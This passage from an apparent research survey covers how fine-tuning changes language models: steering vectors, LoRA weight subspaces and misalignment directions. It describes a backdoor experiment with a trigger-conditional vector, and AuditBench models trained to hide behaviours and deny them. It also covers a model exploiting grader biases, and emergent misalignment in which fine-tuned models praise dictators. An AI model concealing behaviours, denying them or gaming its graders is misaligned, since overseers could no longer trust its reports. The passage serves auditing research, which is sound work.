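The shift adapter shows that a solution with one direction per layer exists, but not that ordinary fine-tuning finds it. On Mistral-7B's traits, a shift adapter reached 97% of LoRA's gain, while the mean of what LoRA itself adds kept only 76%. Across all models, the mean of what LoRA adds had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the shift adapter on the tasks, compared with 0.06 for a random adapter. The two directions are clearly related, but 0.64 corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees. Two shift adapters trained for the same behaviour from different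 random seeds can differ even more. In one model their similarity averaged 0.13, yet every point on the straight line between them still produced the behaviour. Because many directions can produce the same behaviour, it is risky to compare two fine-tunes by the angle between their vectors.

On the lookup table, which tests arbitrary rules, LoRA's mean alone kept 64% of the gain, the least of any benchmark. A shift adapter trained directly on a table could learn up to roughly 200 entries, while LoRA learned 500 with about 95% accuracy. LoRA relied less on a constant as the tables grew. Its mean alone kept 76% of the gain with 100 entries and 14% with 500.

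Gröger and colleagues also split the table-reading vector into two parts. They averaged 24 shift adapters, each trained on a different table, to get the part common to all of them. With only this common part added, the model answered as if it were looking something up, but it made up the entry 98% of the time. They then kept the common part in place and trained a second vector on one particular table. The second vector had no visible effect alone, but with both vectors added, the model returned that table's entries. One vector per layer can therefore hold an operation and about 200 unrelated facts. This means that the number of directions does not measure how much a model has learned, and a single vector found in an audit may encode more than one idea.

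The shift adapter, which only adds a constant, cannot learn some rules. When the task was to count the vowels in the input and give the remainder after division by three, chance accuracy was 0.33. A rank-64 LoRA adapter reached 0.55 and 0.52 on two models, while the shift adapter reached 0.37 and 0.36.

### One vector per task does not make a shared subspace

The results of Gröger and colleagues support the one-direction claim, with the reservations above, but leave the shared-subspace claim open, because the vectors for their seventeen tasks could span seventeen dimensions or only two. Their comparisons between tasks suggest that the vectors are at least distinct. A shift adapter raised accuracy on its own task by an average of 12.4 percentage points. On the other sixteen tasks, it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, the same drop as a random vector of the same length caused. Averaging the shift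 adapters of different behaviours gave a score below the base model's.

That does not rule out a shared subspace. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) lie in the same plane but are orthogonal, and a model that improves when the first is added may not improve at all when the second is added instead.

Another measurement, by Gröger and colleagues, is harder to interpret. They rotated a trait's vector away from its trained direction and recorded the angle at which half of the gain was lost. This angle was 44 degrees when they rotated towards a random direction and 26 degrees when they rotated towards another trait's vector. The model evidently responds more strongly to directions that carry some other trait than to random ones, which would be true whether or not the traits share a basis. They also trained a vector for each of 75 behaviours in 14 models and found that the angles between the vectors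 form a similar pattern in each model. This similarity could occur with any number of dimensions. Counting the dimensions requires comparing many fine-tunes against a matched null.

### Constant vectors in out-of-context reasoning

A constant push can also account for some out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model draws conclusions that no single training example contains. For example, a model trained on the distances from "City 12345" to other cities can afterwards name the city. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of Gemma 3 12B after several kinds of such training. In one, the model learned to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, and later described itself as risk-seeking or cautious to match. In another, it saw inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and later described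 the function.

They put a rank-64 LoRA adapter on a single layer, which often worked at least as well as adapters on all layers. Then they collected the vectors that the adapter added at the last 20 tokens of both a training example and an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter used about one of its 64 available dimensions.

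Random adapters do well on such a measure, so the interventions are better evidence. Wang, Engels and colleagues extracted a single vector from the adapter and added it to the base model. On the function task, adding it in early layers reproduced the generalisation, though less reliably than the adapter did. Vectors that they trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better on the tasks where LoRA generalised. For the cities and functions, however, they added the vector only at the tokens of the code name. The vector was the same each time, but where it was added depended on the text, so "constant steering vector" describes these cases only loosely.

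The directions were again far from unique. For the city task, an obvious candidate is the activation for "London" minus the activation for the code name. This difference also worked as a steering vector in early layers, but the learned vectors had very little similarity to it. Vectors trained with different random seeds also had little similarity to one another.

Their backdoor experiment shows that a constant vector can produce conditional behaviour. They trained the model to choose the risky option when the prompt contained a trigger and the safe option otherwise. Adding the same vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, was enough to produce this behaviour almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The vector may change which earlier tokens the model attends to, so that the trigger affects the choice when it is present. An auditor could therefore find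 the same activation shift on every input even though the model behaves differently on a few of them. Neither LoRA nor the vector made the model report that it had a backdoor, so this case explains conditional behaviour but not out-of-context reasoning.

### Traces in unrelated text

As the Trafalgar passage suggests, an auditor may not need to know which inputs matter if fine-tuning shifts the activations in the same direction on every input. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces of this kind. When they added the activation difference over the first few tokens of random text to the model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data. A language-model agent given these differences identified the subject of the fine-tuning much better than agents that could only question the model.

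Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces. This fits their suspicion that the traces are a form of overfitting. When every training example is about one subject, a permanent push towards that subject lowers the error and has no drawback during training. When the data also includes ordinary text, the same push makes the model worse at predicting that text.

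The finding raises a possible problem for the one-direction claim, because researchers usually test their methods on models they have fine-tuned on one narrow dataset. In such models, the mean activation difference may represent the dataset's subject matter more than the trait under study. Researchers can check this with little effort by running a second fine-tune on mixed data. If the resulting model still has the trait but not the direction, the trait did not depend on that direction.

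### Truncating the weight update

An investigator can also look for a dominant direction in the weights. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a weight update as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an activation z, the first piece adds the fixed direction u₁ with strength σ₁(v₁ · z). Rank-1 truncation keeps only the first piece of each matrix.

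AuditBench is a set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering a particular group of users. The models were trained with LoRA and then trained further to deny the behaviour. Truncation should help if the strongest piece carries the behaviour and the weaker ones carry the denial. A GPT-5 investigator read each truncated model's answers to 15 general prompts about its quirks and made ten guesses, succeeding if at least one was right. It succeeded in 85–98% of attempts on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but in only 18–38% on models trained on conversations demonstrating it.

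One explanation is the geometry of the updates, which were more concentrated in their first piece when the models were trained on documents. Another is that the models trained on conversations had learned less well to describe their own behaviour. Even before the training in denial, they admitted to it only 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the models trained on documents. If a model never learned to describe its behaviour, removing the denial by truncation can't make it confess. Scoring the truncated models' behaviour as well as their admissions would help to separate the two explanations.

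The number of behaviours also seems to matter. Another model had learned to exploit 52 biases of the system that graded its answers. When its adapter was truncated to rank 1, the investigator found none of them. At ranks 2 and 3 it identified three, and it suspected the grading system as their common cause only at rank 3. This is a single model, but the result suggests that rank 1 works on AuditBench partly because each model there has exactly one hidden behaviour. A rank-1 adapter is also more complex than its name suggests, because it still has a separate direction at each matrix it modifies.

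### GPT-6 Astra's weight edit

An edit written by a language model has the same mathematical form. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without any training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The small model's main fault was repeating itself until it ran out of space, which happened in 93% of its answers according to Barry (2026) in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* When the model loops, its residual stream shifts in a consistent direction, and Astra edited two layers to push it the opposite way.

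Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the edit amounts to steering. It adds a fixed direction v to the activations, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activation h:

change = v (w · h)

where w is a vector that determines how strongly to push. Astra had built v from short artificial passages with and without repetition, which worked better than building it from the small model's real answers. Training w while keeping v the same improved the edit further.

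In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained only the weights with the largest gradients, between 140 and 139,750 of them. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, accuracy rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave only 16.3%. The weights with the largest gradients mostly multiply a coordinate of the activation that hardly changes from one token to the next, so the edit adds nearly the same vector at every token. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model, one in each of the first three layers, matched the accuracy of such an edit.

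The two edits repair the same fault in different ways. With the 32,768-token limit, Astra's edit scored 52.1% in Syed's reproduction, Syed's edit at half strength scored 46.7%, and the two together scored 62.2%. Combining them should have gained little if they had made the same correction.

The Astra case is only weak evidence about learned concepts. Astra chose to write an edit with a fixed direction, so the edit's low dimension reflects that choice, just as a LoRA adapter's rank reflects its designer's choice. Similarly, some variants of LoRA confine the update to a basis fixed beforehand or learned across tasks, so the update lies in that basis by construction. Removing a loop also uncovers an ability the model already had instead of adding one. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra could not meaningfully improve mathematics.

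### Layer, token, inputs, and mean or PCA

Four choices can change the answer, so an experimenter should settle them before seeing the result, or else report every variant.

No single layer suits every concept. In Gemma 3 12B, the best layer was 22 for risky choices, 15 for recognising Tokyo and 2 for the function 3x + 2. Agreement between methods also depends on depth. For the traits, the cosine similarity between the vectors that LoRA and the shift adapter add rose from 0.15 in the first tenth of the layers to 0.52 in the last. High agreement near the output may be misleading, because two models that are both about to write a French word will have similar activations there, whatever caused them to write in French. Testing every layer takes little compute, but if the experimenter then picks the best one, the final score has to come from inputs that weren't used to pick it.

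The token position at which the mean is estimated can reverse a conclusion. Gröger and colleagues usually used the last token of the prompt, which gave the 85% and 61% on the tasks. When they estimated the mean over all the prompt's tokens, the mean alone kept 70% of the gain and removing it left 93%, which suggests that the mean hardly matters. They also found that, on six behaviours and tasks, an adapter active only while the model read the prompt kept 83% of its gain, and one active only while the model wrote the answer kept 12%. The last token of the prompt is therefore a sensible default, but two base models without instruction tuning took on the pirate persona mainly through the adapter's effect while they wrote the answer.

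The kind of input matters more than the number of inputs. The mean from ten prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.988 to the mean from 200. Three sets are worth measuring separately: prompts that should bring out the concept (criticism, for the apologising model), similar prompts that should not, and unrelated text. A direction that is equally strong in all three may reflect the subject or style of the training data. The inputs also have to be new to the fine-tuned model. After training on 8 of a table's 26 keys, a shift adapter answered correctly on 28% of prompts containing a key it had seen and 0.1% of those containing a key it had not, so a score on the training inputs alone would have made memorised entries look like a learned rule.

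Whether to use the mean or PCA depends on what kind of single direction one expects. Ordinary PCA first subtracts the mean. For the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), it gives (0, 1) as the only component, explaining 100% of the variance, and discards the direction (1, 0), which accounts for 90% of the energy (total squared length). Without the subtraction, (1, 0) is the first component.

The mean has the opposite weakness, because its share of the energy can be low even when the one-direction claim holds. Suppose three inputs have the differences (1, 0), (3, 0) and (−2, 0), as an edit like Astra's could produce, with a fixed direction and a strength that varies and can change sign. All three lie on one line, but the positive and negative values partly cancel, so the mean's share is only about 10%. A low share therefore refutes the claim only if PCA without subtracting the mean also shows that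 the differences spread over many directions.

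## How to test for a shared subspace in the weights of many fine-tuned models

Testing the shared-subspace claim requires many fine-tunes of one base model. Weight updates are convenient to study because developers have published thousands of LoRA adapters, and researchers can compare them without running the model. The largest study of this kind found what looks like a small shared subspace in every collection it examined. But part of that result comes from the base model or from arithmetic, and a later comparison with random adapters found much less sharing.

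### The Universal Weight Subspace algorithm

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, argue that networks with the same architecture learn weights in one small subspace per layer, largely regardless of their training data. Their algorithm treats each layer separately:

1. Stack the matching weight matrices of all the models.
2. Compute one average column over all models and all columns, and subtract it from every column.
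3. Unfold the stack by laying the matrices side by side. Five hundred matrices with 4,096 columns each become one matrix with about two million columns.
4. Find this matrix's principal components by SVD.
5. Keep the fewest directions that together explain a chosen share of the variance, such as 90%.
6. Reconstruct each model by projecting its columns onto these directions and adding the average back.

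The same steps work on rows. For LoRA adapters, the team decomposed the stored matrices B and A separately, so 500 adapters of rank 16 give 8,000 vectors for each matrix.

This is PCA in which each data point is a column of a weight update rather than a whole model. If the columns of every update lie in the same 16-dimensional subspace, every update adds its output along the same 16 directions, and an auditor could monitor those directions. But the updates need not be linear combinations of 16 basic updates. A matrix whose 4,096 columns lie in a 16-dimensional subspace still has 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 free numbers, so thousands of linearly independent updates are possible. Even if the rows also lie in a shared 16-dimensional subspace, there can be 16 × 16 = 256 linearly independent updates.

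### Results on held-out models

Kaushik and colleagues collected 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different instruction-following task. They also collected about 500 vision transformers (networks that classify images) and 50 fine-tuned LLaMA-8B models. In each collection, a few directions explained most of the variance. For the Mistral adapters, they reported 16 or fewer such directions per layer.

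They then took five vision transformers from outside the collection and projected their weights, except those of the first and last layers, onto a 16-dimensional subspace. Accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%, compared with a drop from 94.4% to 94.1% for models inside the collection. On the Mistral adapters, they held out nine tasks and varied how many of the other adapters they used to find the subspace. Rouge-L measures the overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer.

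| Adapters used to find the subspace | Rouge-L on nine held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| 50 | 55.8 |
| 150 | 66.1 |
| 250 | 71.9 |
| 450 | 72.3 |
| None (each task's own adapter, unchanged) | 73.7 |

The subspace found from 450 adapters kept 98% of the score on tasks not used to find it. This is the study's best evidence for a shared subspace in a language model. To interpret this result, readers also need the number of directions in each subspace and the base model's score without any adapter, since Mistral-7B-Instruct can already do part of many tasks.

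As a control, Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt adapters from directions ranked below the ones they had kept, and performance dropped sharply. This was bound to happen for adapters in the collection, because PCA ranks directions by how much of the variation in those same adapters they capture. A drop is therefore informative only on held-out tasks.

They also trained new models inside the subspace, adjusting only the coefficients. A vision transformer with about 10,000 trained numbers reached 90.1% accuracy on a test with 100 kinds of object, compared with 92.8% when all 86 million weights were trained. The gap was wider on a flower-recognition test, 90.1% against 98.8%. The success of this training is weak evidence for a special subspace, because Aghajanyan and colleagues also succeeded with random subspaces.

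### What a common starting point contributes

The hundredth weight in a layer plays much the same role in every fine-tune of one base model, so it makes sense to stack the models' weights. Networks trained from different random weights lack this correspondence, because their internal units can come in any order.

The common starting point also creates similarity unrelated to fine-tuning. Suppose a base model has a weight matrix with the columns (5, 1) and (1, 5). Fine-tuning adds (0.1, 0.1) to the first column in model P and subtracts the same vector in model Q. The average over both models and both columns is (3, 3). Subtracting it leaves (2.1, −1.9) and (−2, 2) for P, and (1.9, −2.1) and (−2, 2) for Q. The first principal component is (1, −1), and it explains 99.9% of the variance. Both updates lie along (1, 1), so keeping only enough components to explain 99% of the variance would discard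 them. Rebuilding P and Q from the average and the first component gives the base model's weights in both cases.

Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm centres the weights in this way. Subtracting a separate average for each weight would have removed the base model. The problem affects the 50 LLaMA models and any other collection of full weights fine-tuned from the same base model, because a rebuilt model may score well mainly by resembling the base. LoRA adapters contain only the updates to the base model, so this objection doesn't apply to the Mistral result.

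LoRA adapters can have another shared starting point, however, because the matrix A begins as random numbers, which are the same for every adapter trained with the same random seed. If A changes little in training, the A matrices of hundreds of rank-16 adapters stay close to one another, and the stacked adapters will have about 16 dominant directions whatever the tasks were. The reported "16 or fewer" matches the adapters' rank, so this explanation is worth ruling out. B begins at zero, so an analyst can check whether B alone shows the same concentration.

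The factors are also partly arbitrary, because BR and R⁻¹A give the same update as B and A for any invertible matrix R. Kaushik and colleagues point out that their LoRA analysis therefore describes the stored factors, and that analyzing the product BA would avoid the ambiguity.

Fine-tunes of one model should share some input directions even with different seeds. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of outer products of error vectors and input activations, so its rows are linear combinations of activations. If all text produces activations that vary mostly along a few directions, all updates will favour those directions. Kaushik and colleagues prove that two networks trained on similar data end up with similar weight subspaces if each layer's dominant subspace is the one in which its inputs vary most. They assume this condition rather than deriving it for real networks. If it holds,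 the shared directions reflect how the base model encodes text in general and may reveal little about what a particular fine-tune learned.

The study included nine ResNet-50 image networks trained from scratch on different datasets, with no common starting point. The networks averaged 81.0% on five tests, and their held-out reconstructions at the 80% variance threshold averaged 77.9%. Here the data points were kernels, the small grids of weights that such networks slide across an image. A 3 × 3 kernel has only nine numbers, so the space had at most nine dimensions even before any reduction.

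### What the theorem guarantees

The study also contains a theorem about how well T tasks reveal a shared subspace. It treats each task's ideal solution as a vector in a space of functions, and considers the k directions that explain most of the variation among all possible tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between this true subspace and the one estimated from trained models is at most

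(2/γ) × [3B² √(ln(2/δ)/T) + 2B · mean(η) + mean(η²)]

B is an upper limit on the length of the task vectors. Each task has its own η, the distance between the trained model and the ideal solution. The eigengap γ is the difference between the variation along the k-th direction and along the next one. If the variation is nearly equal, a small error can swap the two directions, which is why γ is in the denominator.

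The first term in the brackets falls as one over the square root of T, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. The other two terms don't shrink with more tasks, because they come from imperfect training. At realistic sizes the guarantee is very loose. With B = 1, δ = 0.05, perfect training and 500 tasks, the bracket is 0.26. For k = 16, γ can be at most 1/16, because the sixteen largest amounts of variation add up to at most B². The bound is therefore at least 8.2, but the distance between two subspaces, measured this way, never exceeds 1, so the bound excludes nothing. It can't fall below 1 until there are about 34,000 tasks.

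The theorem is about estimating a shared subspace, and Kaushik and colleagues state that it does not imply that a low-rank one exists. If tasks vary almost equally along 1,000 directions, the estimate of the top 16 still converges given enough tasks and good enough training, but those 16 explain less than 2% of the variation. The theorem also concerns functions, while the algorithm works on weights. The two correspond when every model stays close enough to a common base for a linear approximation to hold and the analyst subtracts the average model.

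### The arithmetic of chance

Even random weights overlap somewhat, and the amount depends on the method. When each whole model is one data point, N models always fit into N − 1 dimensions after PCA subtracts their average.

When the columns are the data points, the quantity to measure is the overlap between subspaces. As in the toy spectrum, an r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains on average r/d of a random vector's squared length, so two random r-dimensional subspaces also overlap by r/d on average. For two rank-16 adapters in a layer of width 4,096, the overlap expected by chance is 16/4,096, or 0.4%. Even a 4% overlap between two real adapters would therefore be ten times the chance level.

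A large collection of adapters can appear to share a subspace only because it has more columns than the layer has dimensions. Five hundred rank-16 adapters supply 8,000 columns, but a layer of width 4,096 has room for only 4,096 independent ones. The columns of 256 unrelated adapters are enough to span that whole space, so every adapter added after that lies completely inside it, even if it consists of random numbers. Finding that 8,000 columns need only 4,096 dimensions is therefore not evidence of shared structure.

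The held-out scores for Mistral level off at about the point where the adapters would span nearly the whole layer. Fifty adapters span 800 dimensions, which contain 20% of a random vector's squared length, while 250 adapters span 4,000 dimensions, which contain 98%. If the subspaces grew as adapters were added, chance would explain much of the rise in scores from 55.8 to 71.9. If each subspace instead had a fixed size of a few dozen directions, chance would contribute less than 1%, and the rise would have to come from real similarity between the tasks.

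A steep spectrum, in which a few directions explain most of the variance, is unlikely to arise by chance. Among 8,000 random columns of equal length, the top 16 directions would explain only about 1% of the variance. More likely causes include shared tasks, a shared random seed or a few very large adapters.

### A matched null

The r/d formula assumes that an adapter uses its 16 directions equally. Real adapters usually don't, and uneven adapters are easier to compress whether or not they resemble one another. A fair comparison needs random adapters that are uneven in the same way. *LORASPACE* (Sathiyalogeswaran, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) builds such a matched null by replacing each adapter's directions with random ones while keeping the shape of every layer and the adapter's singular values, which measure how strongly it uses each direction.

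They scaled all factors to the same overall size, then counted the directions needed to keep 99% of the energy in the real collection and in the random one. The table also gives the number of directions needed divided by the sum of the adapters' ranks, a simpler figure that one might report without a null.

| Collection | Adapters | Directions needed, relative to summed ranks | Directions needed, relative to matched null |
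|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Hub: related language tasks | 48 | 60% | 70% |
| Uncurated language adapters | 12 | 84% | 92% |
| LoRA-Hub and the uncurated adapters together | 60 | 52% | 67% |
| LoRA-Retriever: deliberately varied language tasks | 48 | 98% | 100% |
| Adapters for an image generator | 17 | 46% | 98% |

The image adapters need less than half as many dimensions as their summed ranks, but this is weak evidence of a shared subspace because the null, random adapters of the same shape, needs almost as few. Their summed ranks exceed the width of the layers, so even random adapters have to overlap. The LoRA-Retriever adapters also match their null, although their layers are wide enough that they don't have to overlap.

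The adapters in LoRA-Hub, a collection for the language model FLAN-T5, do share a subspace. They need roughly 460 directions, about 30% fewer than the 660 needed for random adapters. Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues tentatively attribute this to shared task structure, but note that the control cannot isolate training data as the cause. They drew only one random comparison per layer and averaged over layers, so small departures from chance, such as 98%, mean little.

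The adapters share far too little to be described by a short list of directions. The 48 tasks still need almost ten directions each, on average, and the total keeps growing as adapters are added. Doubling the number of adapters multiplies the total by about 1.8 for LoRA-Hub and 1.9 for LoRA-Retriever. If the adapters shared a small basis, this growth would soon stop. It does nearly stop in the full LoRA-Hub collection of 196 adapters, but only because the layer width limits the number of directions. Each new adapter adds about 11 directions until there are 64 adapters, whose summed ranks equal the layer width, and about one after that.

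Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues also held out each of the 17 image adapters in turn and projected it onto a basis built from the other 16. On average, the projection kept only 30% of the adapter's energy. The basis had about 820 directions on each side of the matrix. In a square layer of width 1,280, a random update would keep about (820/1,280)², or 41%, so the basis probably captured no more energy than expected by chance, although the layers vary in shape. Adding about 12 directions per layer raised the captured energy to 99%. In this collection, each adapter seems to have a few directions of its own and little in common with the rest, which is the position midway between the shared-basis and distributed-encoding views.

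The language adapters gave a more favourable result. The 12 uncurated adapters need 155 directions on their own but add only 35 to a basis for 48 LoRA-Hub tasks. The combined collection needs 67% as many directions as its null, so the limited width doesn't explain all of this reduction.

A 99% threshold may be too strict if the weakest directions do nothing. When Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues cut the image basis from about 800 directions to 49, combinations of five adapters still produced nearly the same pictures, with a similarity of 0.967, where 1 means identical. A random basis of the same size gave 0.877, and a basis from a different collection gave 0.901. At full size, the choice of basis made no difference to quality, because a large basis will contain nearly everything, so these controls need a small one. The 49 directions still amount to about three for each of the 17 adapters,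 and most of the reduction came from dropping weak directions within each adapter, not from overlap between adapters.

### Rebuilding adapters from shared vectors

The results most favourable to a shared subspace come from attempts to replace many adapters with one set of vectors. In *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning*, Kaushik, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) introduce Share, which stacks the adapters' factors, centres them, applies SVD and keeps the top k directions. For a new task, Share can add a few temporary directions, train them, and then recompute the shared set. They found that directions explaining as little as 60% of the variance could be enough.

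Share processed a library of 500 Mistral-7B adapters in ten steps, using 32 shared directions. Most of the tracked tasks kept 90–99% of the score they had when first added. These percentages measure forgetting, not how faithfully Share reproduced the original adapters. On nine held-out tasks, Share averaged 55.9 on Rouge-L, against 73.8 for the tasks' own adapters. The 32 directions thus preserved about three quarters of the adapters' score, including whatever the base model would score without an adapter.

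Kaushik, Vaidya and colleagues also used Share on six language-understanding tasks in sequence. It averaged 78.7, compared with 83.4 for separate LoRA adapters. Further training of the coefficients, with access to data from all six tasks, closed the gap. So the shared directions could express good solutions, but this again shows only that training can succeed inside a small subspace.

### Evidence from merging

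Research on merging, which combines several adapters into one, suggests less overlap. Jeong, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging*, split each adapter into rank-one pieces, each the product of an output direction b and an input direction a. They measured how many dimensions these pieces span by the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the energy along the i-th singular direction. Two equally strong perpendicular directions have an effective rank of 2, and the value approaches 1 as one of them dominates. When Jeong and colleagues pooled the pieces from all tasks, the effective rank was about 70% of the sum of the tasks' separate effective ranks. They concluded that most task directions are approximately independent.

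This 70% looks like the LoRA-Hub figure, but it is a fraction of the summed effective ranks, not of a random baseline. It also doesn't show that 30% of the directions are shared. Suppose two tasks have one direction each, perpendicular to each other, and one is three times as long as the other. Their energies are 90% and 10% of the total, so the effective rank is 1.38, which is 69% of the sum of 2 even though the directions don't overlap. A figure of 70% is therefore consistent with complete independence unless the analyst first scales the pieces to equal length.

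Jeong and colleagues also treated each task's whole update as a single vector, and the effective rank was much lower. They took this as a sign that merging whole updates loses directions. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because eight whole updates can span at most eight dimensions, however many pieces each contains.

*Compress then Merge* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that adapters with large updates dominate a joint SVD, so keeping only a few directions does the most damage to tasks with small updates. Its method rescales the updates before looking for a shared subspace, then merges the adapters inside it. This outperformed other ways of producing a single low-rank adapter, but did not fully match merging without a limit on rank. The paper also reports that the combined factors of several adapters typically have full rank, so any shared subspace is at best approximate.

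The Universal Weight Subspace study includes a merging result that is more useful as a test of reconstruction. Kaushik and colleagues built one basis from eight image-classification adapters but kept separate coefficients for each task, so they did not merge the adapters. The rebuilt models retained an average of 83.5% of the original accuracy, ranging from 61% for traffic signs to 98.5% for scenes, so the basis did not fit all the adapters well even though it was built from them.

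### Why the studies disagree

The studies use the same word, subspace, for different objects. Share and the Universal Weight Subspace algorithm look for overlap between columns of the factors, while Jeong and colleagues look for overlap between products of columns and rows. The cosine similarity of two rank-one pieces is the product of two similarities:

(b₁ · b₂) × (a₁ · a₂)

If two rank-one pieces have output directions with a similarity of 0.3 and input directions with a similarity of 0.3, the pieces themselves have a similarity of only 0.09, because the similarities multiply. Two updates that add the same output in response to perpendicular inputs have the same output direction, yet their pieces are perpendicular. Two adapters can therefore share output directions even when their pieces barely overlap. The output directions matter more to an auditor who wants to know where in the activations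 to look, while the pieces matter more to someone who wants to add updates together.

The studies also set different thresholds and used different collections.

| Study | What it compares | Criterion | Collection | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Weight Subspace | Columns and rows of the factors | Share of variance, task score | 500 instruction tasks | Few directions, 98% of held-out score |
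| Share | Columns and rows of the factors | Top 32 directions, task score | Library of 500 instruction tasks | About 76% of held-out score |
| LoRASpace | Columns and rows of the factors, equal size | 99% of energy, matched null | 48 related or 48 varied language tasks | 30% below chance, or at chance |
| Jeong and colleagues | Rank-one products | Effective rank | Eight image and six language-inference tasks | About 70% of the summed effective rank |

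A test that uses a threshold of 60% of the variance can detect a few strong common directions and miss hundreds of weak individual ones, while a threshold of 99% includes them all. Task scores are a more lenient measure than either, since the base model makes up for whatever the reconstruction loses. The choice of tasks probably matters just as much. The 500 Mistral tasks come from one collection of written instructions, so a held-out task may closely resemble others in the collection, whereas the LoRA-Retriever tasks were chosen to be different. Within LoRASpace, where the method stayed the same, switching from related to varied tasks moved the result from 30% below chance to chance.

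The weight evidence therefore supports a limited version of the shared-subspace claim, that weight updates for related tasks overlap more than random updates do. It gives little support to the claim that a few dozen directions span all learned concepts. Nearly all of these adapters teach tasks or image styles, and traits such as excessive apology could behave differently.

### Comparing whole updates

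To learn whether learned concepts are mixtures of a few others, an analyst has to treat each fine-tune's complete update as one data point, as in the toy spectrum. For LoRA this is cheap. The dot product of two updates, with all their matching entries multiplied and added, is

⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = trace(B₁ᵀB₂A₂A₁ᵀ)

For rank-16 adapters, computing the inner product of two updates involves only 16 × 16 matrices after the first multiplications. The result doesn't depend on how the software split each update into B and A. Adding the inner products over all layers gives one number per pair of adapters, and for 500 adapters, the resulting 500 × 500 table contains all that PCA needs. The analyst should first scale every update to the same length, so that large ones don't dominate, then subtract the average update and report its size separately. A large average may reflect answer format or the training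 recipe.

Making the same table for several draws of a matched null shows how steep a spectrum chance can produce. A second null could come from models fine-tuned on the same inputs with the answers shuffled. Their updates would still reflect the base model's preferred input directions and the effects of the training recipe, but not the task, so only overlap beyond theirs would count as evidence of shared concepts. For the held-out test, the analyst should remove whole families of tasks, such as everything involving translation, and compare the rebuilt adapters with both the unadapted base model and adapters rebuilt from a random basis of equal size. All the adapters should also have had similar amounts of training, since the subspace can drift during training.

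## How to test for shared directions in the activations of many fine-tuned models

A test on activations can link a shared direction to a behaviour, which comparing weight updates alone cannot do. If a direction taken from one fine-tuned model also controls the behaviour of another, the two models share something that affects that behaviour. Most experiments of this kind concern one trait, emergent misalignment. They found close agreement between models trained on different subjects, but much less between models trained on different data formats.

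### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a model they fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Its rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

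Later experiments used models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. A second language model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Studies use different questions and thresholds, so their misalignment rates are not comparable.

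This trait is useful for testing shared directions because datasets on unrelated subjects produce it, so any overlap between the fine-tuned models can't come from the subject matter. But even perfect overlap would show only that several datasets teach one concept in the same way, while the shared-subspace claim is about many concepts.

### One direction in several fine-tuned models

In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues made several misaligned fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and extracted a misalignment direction from each by subtracting one average activation from another. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, these directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction at every layer reduced its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it at layer 24 alone reduced them to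 4%. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data and with other adapter settings reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

Some of this agreement could come from the base model, depending on how researchers extract the direction. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, subtract the average activation over aligned answers from the average over misaligned answers to the same prompts. These averages presumably already differ in a base model trained on text about villains, and all models fine-tuned from it would inherit that difference.

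*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* avoids this problem by comparing the activation shifts caused by the medical, financial and sports adapters. The three shifts had a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. The agreement also showed in behaviour. Training on financial advice raised the model's preference for misaligned answers to medical questions by 51 nats (units of log-probability), and training on medical advice raised the preference on financial questions by 11 nats.

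### Different updates, same effect

A rank-1 adapter writes a single direction into the residual stream. In the experiments of Soligo and colleagues, this direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction, slightly above the 0.014 typical between random directions in the model. Removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's output reduced misaligned answers only from 17% to 13%, although removing it from the activations had almost eliminated them.

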